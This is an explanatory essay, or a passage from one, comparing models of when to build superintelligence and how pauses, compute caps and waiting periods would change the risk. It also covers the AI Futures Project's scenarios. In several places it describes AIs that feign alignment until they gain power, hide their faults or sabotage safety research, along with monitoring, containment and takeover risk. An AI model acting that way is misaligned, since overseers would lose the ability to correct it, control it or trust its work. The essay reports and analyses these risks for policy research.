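These models treat the launch date as something one person can set. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that real attempts to change it may do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or, if the rules exempt national security, into secretive military programmes. Countries may cheat on an agreement or start a conflict over accusations of cheating. Badly written rules may add paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the main risks.

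A pause that holds could also cause harm. An overhang could build up, a recession could make people more hostile to one another, and the powers needed for enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. The world would be exposed for longer to existing dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. A temporary halt might even become permanent. Most leaders at any time will be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

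Campaigning for a pause has risks even if it fails. If no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one may lose credibility. AI companies may unite against safety researchers, and some campaigners may turn to violence. Bostrom also says a campaign could help, because governments might fund more safety research as a compromise.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some of them are alternatives. For example, a pause that rivals evade within a year is unlikely to become a permanent ban. One reader replied that the danger of pausing too early may have been real in 2023 but seems unlikely in 2026, which is close to Amodei's view. The list is a reason to compare particular proposals, which Bostrom does briefly. He finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up, although he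 puts the current lead at only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### Objections to the calculation

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He points out that the models sometimes favour launching immediately even when doing so has a 95% chance of killing everyone. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. Waiting then achieves almost nothing, so the choice is again close to one between launching immediately and never launching.

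His main objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. He also thinks it replaces what people want with an estimate of what would benefit them. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but many people do want humanity to continue after they die, and a count of their remaining years does not include that wish.

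Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive. An old person may accept a delay for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want to hurry for the grandparent's. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That is plausible for living relatives, but a wish for humanity to survive has no opposite preference to cancel it.

Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A supporter of speed could reply that delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might have lived. In the forum debate about the paper, one participant argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the people who die without it. Another replied that the disease harms them rather than the government, and that failing to prevent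 a death is different from causing one. On the second view, a launch that killed everyone would be much worse than a delay that failed to prevent the same number of deaths.

A related challenge relies on a variation Bostrom allows, in which the risk is the expected share of humanity that dies. The now-or-never model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97% of people and giving the other 3% very long lives. Nearly everyone would find the second option horrifying, yet anyone who cares about future generations has reason to prefer it, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would produce far more unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but also to doubt that average life expectancy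 can settle the matter.

Another objection is that the models treat death as the worst outcome, although a powerful group or a misaligned AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions. The models also assume that everyone who survives a successful launch receives the full benefit. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years and the break-even risk in the simplest model would still be 77%, but most people would be risking their lives without benefiting.

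People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. If other medical advances cut death rates by 90%, the best wait in the main example would rise from nine years to about 32. Bostrom says such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but does not estimate how likely it is. He told readers that longevity medicine had so far progressed slowly, and that hardly anyone chooses to have their body preserved for possible revival.

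In the basic version of the model, the recommended delay gets shorter each year, because the formula sets a level of risk at which to launch and safety research brings the risk closer to that level. One reader had suspected that the delay would stay the same every year, so that the launch never came.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He says readers will conclude that AI should speed up, while Bostrom can answer that he only worked out the consequences of one moral view. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, as he had earlier studied the impersonal one. This is a fair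 defence of the research, but a weaker defence of ending the paper with a memorable practical slogan, because people can easily repeat the slogan without the moral assumption behind it.

### If future generations count

Bostrom has also explored the opposite assumption. He now summarises his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as showing that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in technology could in theory be best if they lowered existential risk. He also describes a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch advanced AI is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from all other causes.

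If the risk at launch falls as before and b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, Binder's condition gives

p* = b/(b + k)

This has the same form as the earlier formula, but b has replaced the ordinary death rate. An individual death is still a tragedy on the impersonal view, but it does not end humanity's future. Only the chance of another extinction-level catastrophe can then be a comparable reason to hurry. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best waits are:

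| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 102 years |

The last figure, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, is an upper estimate of the risk from natural causes alone. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens presumably make the real risk higher. The longer waits also depend on safety research continuing to cut the risk by 10% every year for decades, which is unlikely.

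The two views can recommend opposite choices. In the main example, waiting 30 years would reduce the risk at launch to 2%. In Bostrom's basic model, however, people alive today would have a shorter life expectancy with that wait than with an immediate launch at a 50% risk, because more than half of them would die before the launch (fewer would at a realistic death rate). On the impersonal view, the 30-year wait is far better unless the other risks are very high.

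Someone who only partly accepts the impersonal view may still want a longer delay. One reader recalculated the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the main example, this assumption would lengthen the wait from nine years to nearly 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

A difficulty with the impersonal view is that if all potential people count equally, there could be so many of them that the eight billion now alive hardly matter. One participant in the forum debate called that a "ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if AI were riskier than he believed. He added that most people save, vote and plan families mainly for the benefit of people who already exist. Bostrom likewise thinks governments act more as if they served present citizens than all possible people. But people can care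 less about future people and still care whether there are any. Countries plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, which suggests at least some concern for people not yet born.

### Risking extinction for prosperity

Advanced AI could also make people much richer, and the economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by g = 10% a year, but each year of using it has a probability δ of ending the world. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Using AI for another year costs δv and gains g, so people should stop when

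v = g/δ

If δ is 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. As people become richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. (Bostrom's γ is different and applies to years of life.) At γ = 1, v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk is 33%. At γ = 2, people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. At γ = 3, the total risk is 2%. If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is only 5, so Americans should not start at all. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the result mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

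His second model has a single gamble at the start. It also allows AI to halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest extinction risk worth taking is:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
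| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can only improve a person's life up to a limit. Longer lives have no such limit, since they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that a person who expects AI to bring wealth but no great medical advances has little reason to risk extinction for it, unless the value of extra consumption falls unusually slowly as people get richer.

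Jones's results also suggest that concern for the future does not always favour caution. With infinite consumption, no medical gain and γ = 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result depends on longer lives producing a larger population. If the world could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and a utilitarian who added up everyone's well-being would see no benefit in them.

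Jones notes two important limitations of his models. They do not include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider extinction worse and accept less risk.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

In Jones's models, humanity faces no extinction risk if it does not use AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject that assumption, because some existing technologies are already dangerous. In the 2024 version of their theory, the yearly hazard δ depends on the level of technology A. The chance of never having an existential catastrophe is e^(−R), where R is the total risk:

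R = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves. The second integral adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years, so passing through a level twice as fast halves the risk there. If humanity has to spend 50 years at a 1% yearly risk before reaching safety, it has about a 61% chance of surviving. At double speed, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78%. Stopping at any level that still carries some risk makes catastrophe certain eventually. If technology will never become safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely.

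They argue that the hazard could eventually fall because richer societies are more willing to pay for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as the world becomes richer, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution. The prospect of faster growth could also make people more careful now, because they would have a better future to protect.

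Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which speeding up only some technologies is disastrous. The hazard at time t is A_t/(1 + t)², where A_t is the level of technology and the denominator represents safety policies and tools that improve independently of it. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and that chance is zero. AI that outpaces laws and safety research resembles this example.

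An argument by Yudkowsky, raised in a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, supports the same conclusion. He argues that developers can divide work on unsafe AGI among more people than work on safe AGI, and that unsafe AGI benefits more from extra computing power, so faster growth would help the dangerous projects most.

The hopeful pattern also requires somebody to act on the growing demand for safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent this. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom but slows the company down. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less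 into safety. In Bostrom's model, this would mean that AGI arrives sooner and with a higher starting risk. The higher risk calls for a longer pause, but the competition that causes it also makes pausing harder for each company.

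## Models of what a delay buys

In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting, regardless of who does the safety research or what they give up to do it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models the safety research explicitly. Its AI company has a limited stock of compute, and any compute it uses for safety research can't be used to serve customers or build better models. Gan can therefore work out how much safety a month of delay produces, when to take that month, and what customers lose.

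The model's main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from later models, and most of Gan's conclusions depend on that number.

### Four ways to slow a company down

Gan's starting point is a list of four options for the US government, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out for the AI Futures Project in *How to pace the US frontier*:

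1. **A temporary pause** on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute**, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share, so auditors would not need to judge what counts as safety research. Publication would also discourage companies from using that share to make their models more capable.
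3. **A lag on the models used for AI research.** Only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier could help to build new ones.
4. **A maximum level of risk**, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

They would begin with the pause, because it is the simplest option, and then move to either the second or the third, which are harder. They consider the fourth the best if a government does it well. But because estimates of risk are subjective, it is also the option that an incompetent or malicious government could most easily get wrong or abuse.

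### State hazard and step hazard

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The AI company in the scenario doubles its compute every six months. It uses half of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Better models also speed up research, so the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

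The danger has two parts. State hazard is the danger, in each month that a model of a given ability exists, that it will act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the company advances, not on how long it takes.

Suppose one stretch of development carries a state hazard of 0.1 and a step hazard of 0.1. At half speed, the step hazard stays at 0.1, but the state hazard doubles to 0.2 because each model is around for twice as long, so the total rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Under these assumptions, slowing down steadily without learning anything makes the world less safe.

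Safety research is what can make the delay worthwhile. It builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the level of capability, h is the state hazard at that level, and k is the step hazard per unit of progress. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theory, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386.

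To estimate how quickly S grows, Gan uses another AI Futures Project judgement, that a system of independent risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that system as a year's pause at the start, with compute held constant. For the pause to have that effect, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share of compute must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies its share by 20, but with diminishing returns the research progresses only about 2.7 times as fast.

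### Promising both safety and speed

A government that slows AI down may want to make two promises. The first is a ceiling on the hazard in any month, which Gan sets at 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. This is a little looser than the AI Futures Project's example. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline accounts for rivals, since the AI Futures Project thinks the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

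Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research works:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
- Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
- With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months.
- The deadline allows 30 months, which is the usual 18 plus 12 more.

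If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 17.2 of the 30 months. If it were less productive, each halving would take longer, and at about 57% of the assumed productivity they would take all 30 months. Below that level, no policy could fulfil both promises.

Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because a company that spent all its compute on safety could never build the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work in practice. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the other seven-eighths into safety research. This policy needs an extra halving, because the last advance carries as much step hazard as state hazard. It keeps both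 promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

If safety research is as productive as assumed, the guaranteed policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. If research is only 0.69 times as productive, the policy would reduce the risk from roughly 88% to 8%.

Most of the benefit of the delay comes from doing the safety research first. The hazard ceiling gives little protection by itself, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, a company develops at full speed until it reaches the same ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the spare compute into safety. The risk is still 64.5%, with the same year of delay.

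### What customers give up

Under the guaranteed policy, customers receive nothing for two and a half years, so their loss over the first two years is 100%. Gan puts their loss over five years at only 13% of the value they would have received, because compute keeps doubling and the models keep improving, so most of the value comes near the end.

If the government can be confident that safety research is as productive as assumed, it can ask for less. The version of the policy with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Development then takes 21% of compute, safety research 40% and customers 39%. The five-year loss falls to 4.1%, but customers still lose about half of the first two years' value, and the risk of catastrophe is 8% rather than 2%. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable to both customers and regulators.

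The estimated losses are probably too low, because the model assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the company does. A company with no customers for 30 months would have no customer revenue, and investors might not keep buying it chips. If compute grew more slowly, repeating the original development would take a larger share of the company's compute and leave less for safety research. The result also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If it took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers would lose 43% of five-year value under the same kind of policy.

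It may be possible to gain some safety without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety research while leaving capability research alone, so that every new ability still arrives on its original date. If the company does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate. For the same loss to customers, also cutting capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point in Gan's tests. People who want advanced AI soon could support such a policy, though its benefit depends on the same unmeasured productivity.

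### When a month of delay helps most

A short pause protects against everything that comes later but leaves the current model around for longer. Its value per month is

v = mA − w

where m is how much safety knowledge the month produces, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard.

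The month reduces the risk from 75% to about 72%, because cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.269 and 1 − e^(−1.269) is about 72%. This is a drop of about 3 percentage points, not 11.7. If the full-speed risk were 25%, with all the hazards scaled down to match, the month would reduce it to about 23%. A month in which the company also moved its capability compute into safety research would reduce the risk about twice as much, from 75% to about 68%.

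The value of a month's delay falls as AI improves and turns negative just before month 16. At that point, a month of safety research would still reduce the danger by about 0.08, because roughly two-thirds of the danger has yet to come. But the current model is about 35 times as dangerous as the first one, so keeping it for another month adds the same amount. A pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7 if the capability compute moves to safety research, but only until month 14.8 if it goes to customers.

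This conflicts with the common advice to save any pause for later. The Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that an early pause keeps people from learning when the critical period will be, and recommends adjustable brakes, such as caps that rise over time.

Gan tests two reasons for waiting. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause, with capability compute moved into safety research, on a full-speed risk of 75%:

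| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if both reasons apply, and even then it reduces the risk by only three points. The gain would be larger if the dangerous period were longer. If it lasted 36 months, the best pause in the last row would start after 26 months and reduce the risk by about six points more than an immediate one. A tripling is also small compared with the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects once developers have AGI. Someone who expects stronger models to make safety research ten or twenty times as productive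 has a better case for waiting than Gan's table suggests.

A late pause also has to begin before the hazard passes the ceiling. On the assumptions in the last row and with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy the rule. Earlier pauses produce too little knowledge that still applies to the final models, and later ones begin after the company has broken the rule. A government aiming for that interval would have little more than two months to recognise it and act.

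### If safety research is less productive

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options at different levels of productivity, adjusting each so that it delays AI by up to a year. The lag, for example, has to be 21 months long rather than nine. Full speed always carries a 75% risk in this comparison, so that only the effect of safety research changes. The risk of catastrophe is then:

| Policy | Productivity as assumed | Half | A quarter |
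|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, with spare compute used for safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Pause, with all compute used for customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Monthly ceiling on hazard | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

A year's delay can therefore reduce the risk to 16% or leave it at 68%, even when safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. The policies that do well move a lot of compute into safety research early. A pause that gives all the compute to customers barely helps, although the AI Futures Project suggests this as one way to enforce a pause.

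The ceiling can be worse than no policy. When research is weak, a company has to go very slowly to stay below the ceiling, and dangerous models are around for so long that a low monthly hazard adds up to more risk than a short period of high hazard would. The lag fails in a similar way, because it slows development most towards the end, when the models are most dangerous. Gan simulates the ceiling with a simple rule rather than the best way of meeting it, so this does not show that every risk limit would backfire. But it suggests that a government should not impose a risk limit and assume that companies will do the right research.

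If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company's compute has quadrupled by the time it resumes, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels.

In this model, an overhang makes people safer, whereas critics of pauses usually warn that it makes them less safe. The result depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could add risk if hurried advances are riskier.

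When Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in proportion, the government still needs safety research to be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed. So people who disagree about the size of the danger can agree on how productive safety research must be for the government to keep both promises. They would still disagree about whether the reduction in risk was worthwhile.

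### How much delay each measure would cause

Gan adjusts most of the policies to use a full year of delay. The measures that companies have offered so far would probably cause much less. They include the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed before new models can help with AI research, and a 14-day version that Anthropic has promised to try. Lifland ran both through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, along with a six-week delay to a pretraining run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of a stricter measure, a limit on capability research of 15% of a company's compute from January 2027.

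| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

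Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The forecasts for the waiting periods assume that companies apply those periods throughout the takeoff.

A six-week delay to pretraining has so little effect because all other work continues. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods and running experiments, and the training run then benefits from what they found.

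A waiting period affects more of the research, but slows it only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the company continues its research with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is not far behind the newest. Suppose the newest model would double the pace of research and the previous one multiplies it by 1.8. Work that would take a year with the newest model then takes about 13.3 months, a delay of some 40 days. The next model arrives late and also has to wait, so the lost time accumulates, which is why the delay to white-collar automation is longer than the delay to automated research. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock find that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait.

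Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promised 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add up to only 84 days. Lifland is more favorable, calling the delay "non-negligible" and the experiment good practice for a longer wait.

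Lifland generously assumes that the 60–90 day wait would apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might therefore avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps. A stricter rule could also forbid training the next model during the wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) decides against this because it would create an overhang and because companies would submit fewer versions for testing if each one held up their training.

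A cap on compute has a larger effect because it removes most of something that all capability research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In an illustrative example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Capping that share at 15% would reduce the pace of progress by about 48%, while a waiting period that made AI researchers 10% less productive would reduce it by only about 6%. The cap would probably slow progress more than the formula behind this estimate implies, because Larsen and Dean count the compute that runs AI researchers as part of the capped share, so the company would also lose research labour.

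This slowdown would be temporary. Going from 64% to 15% divides research compute by a little over four, and a company whose compute doubles every six months would make up the loss in about a year. Limiting the growth of compute would slow progress for longer. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But that model rules out an AI takeoff driven by software alone, the case that most worries the AI Futures Project.

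Two of the group's members, writing as elifland and romeo (2026) in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a cap to a lag. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long term, so they would ideally use both. A cap seems harder to check than a waiting period, because a company can describe capability research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic auditing method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

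Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much these delays would reduce risk. If each were a pause at the very start, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety research, two or three days would reduce a 75% risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Four weeks would reduce it to about 72%, 3.5 to 5 months to between 60% and 64%, and a year to 40%. Later delays would usually achieve less. A cap could achieve more if companies gave the compute it freed to safety research. Larsen and Dean do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put a more durable policy in place.

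Forecasts of when AI would arrive without any of these measures differ by more than most of the delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model but assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value, because such judgements are hard to check. That one change moves the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. A government that introduced a 60-day waiting period therefore could not tell from the arrival date alone whether it had worked.

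## Forecasters who expect fast progress and argue for slower

The AI Futures Project, whose judgements supply the main inputs to Gan's model, has written two long stories about the future of AI. *AI 2027* forecasts what happens if companies keep racing. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what the group would prefer, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. Largely the same people wrote both, and they still expect fast progress while arguing against it.

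### How the group wrote the two scenarios

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking at each point what would most likely happen next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. *AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research in 2027, after which its AIs improve faster and faster.

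The authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They first wrote a "race" ending, in which the AIs pretend to be aligned until people have given them so much power that they can stop pretending. They added a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, though it is only somewhat more hopeful. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, sums up the likely outcome as "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

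The second scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and "the least bad plan we currently know of". The group still tried to predict how China and other countries would behave, including any attempts to thwart the United States, but it had the US government simply follow the group's recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, told Lawfare in August that the aim was "scenario scrutiny". He said many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works out in detail what carrying them out would involve.

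Not much changes in the story until 2028, when AI dominates the US presidential election and the candidates debate five options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed |
| C | Slows by a few months, but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows, and also holds China back, by anything from export controls to sabotage or missile strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify |
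| S | Agrees with other countries to shut development down |

Whoever wins adopts Plan A. Plan S is close to the treaty that Scher and his co-authors drafted.

### A slowdown in which the economy doubles every year

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Like Scher's treaty, it relies on tracking chips and inspecting data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI companies can still keep their customers' conversations private, but they have to publish their research and training methods. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that this means "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

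In the early 2030s, the two governments gradually raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, both at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI that is about as good as the best human experts, but cheaper and faster. Around 2040, once the governments are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use those weapons to seize power. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says this last date is only for the sake of the story, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure superintelligence was safe.

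Progress in this slower scenario would still feel fast. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the scenario's economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and that countries then limit growth to one doubling a year. At today's rate of 3–4%, a doubling takes about 20 years. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the population. According to Alexander, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy that doubled annually would only quadruple. The scenario ties the dividend to the supply of computing power, which may explain the difference, but the figure is hard to take literally.

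If the story is roughly right about growth, expert-level AI cures many diseases in the 2030s, so delaying superintelligence does much less harm than in Bostrom's main example. Alexander tells supporters of fast progress who want a cure for cancer by 2050 that Plan A will deliver one by 2035. But nobody knows whether expert-level AI would be enough to cure these diseases.

### What the authors want the decade for

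Kokotajlo names five problems that come with superintelligence. Losing control of AI worries him most. The others are concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons.

Under the plan, most of the decade goes towards alignment research, done by billions of expert-level AIs inside data centres that they can't escape from. Connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the governments stop before building one.

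Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez three reasons not to do all this in three months. A clever, misaligned AI may hide its faults until it is too late, so researchers can't rely on testing to reveal them quickly. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures themselves also take time. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a few years could plausibly be enough with a billion aligned AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people.

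Getting those first trustworthy researchers is the hard part, because an AI that wants to mislead people could sabotage the research meant to correct it. Alexander admits this bootstrapping problem, but answers that expert-level AIs may not yet be fully hostile, and that with safeguards people can get useful work out of them even if they are not fully aligned. Ten years gives people time to find out whether that's true, but if it isn't, they may need much longer.

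Kokotajlo also wants the decade to spread power. He expects that, by default, a few American companies will pull far ahead. If they stop at a fixed level and publish their methods, companies in other countries can catch up. Governments would then be less able to create a monopoly by nationalising the companies on their territory. He would also like AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, the reverse of what they are doing.

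Alexander gives several reasons for not planning a much longer delay. Treaties fail. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade, and better chips and methods would eventually make such projects possible on academic hardware. The risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also accumulate during the delay. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but by Alexander's reasoning it would become harder to maintain every year.

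Some readers wanted a longer delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong proposed using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising everyone's intelligence substantially was almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely even within 60. But the authors do not insist that ten years is best. In the same discussion, one of them said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

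### When the forecast overtakes the plan

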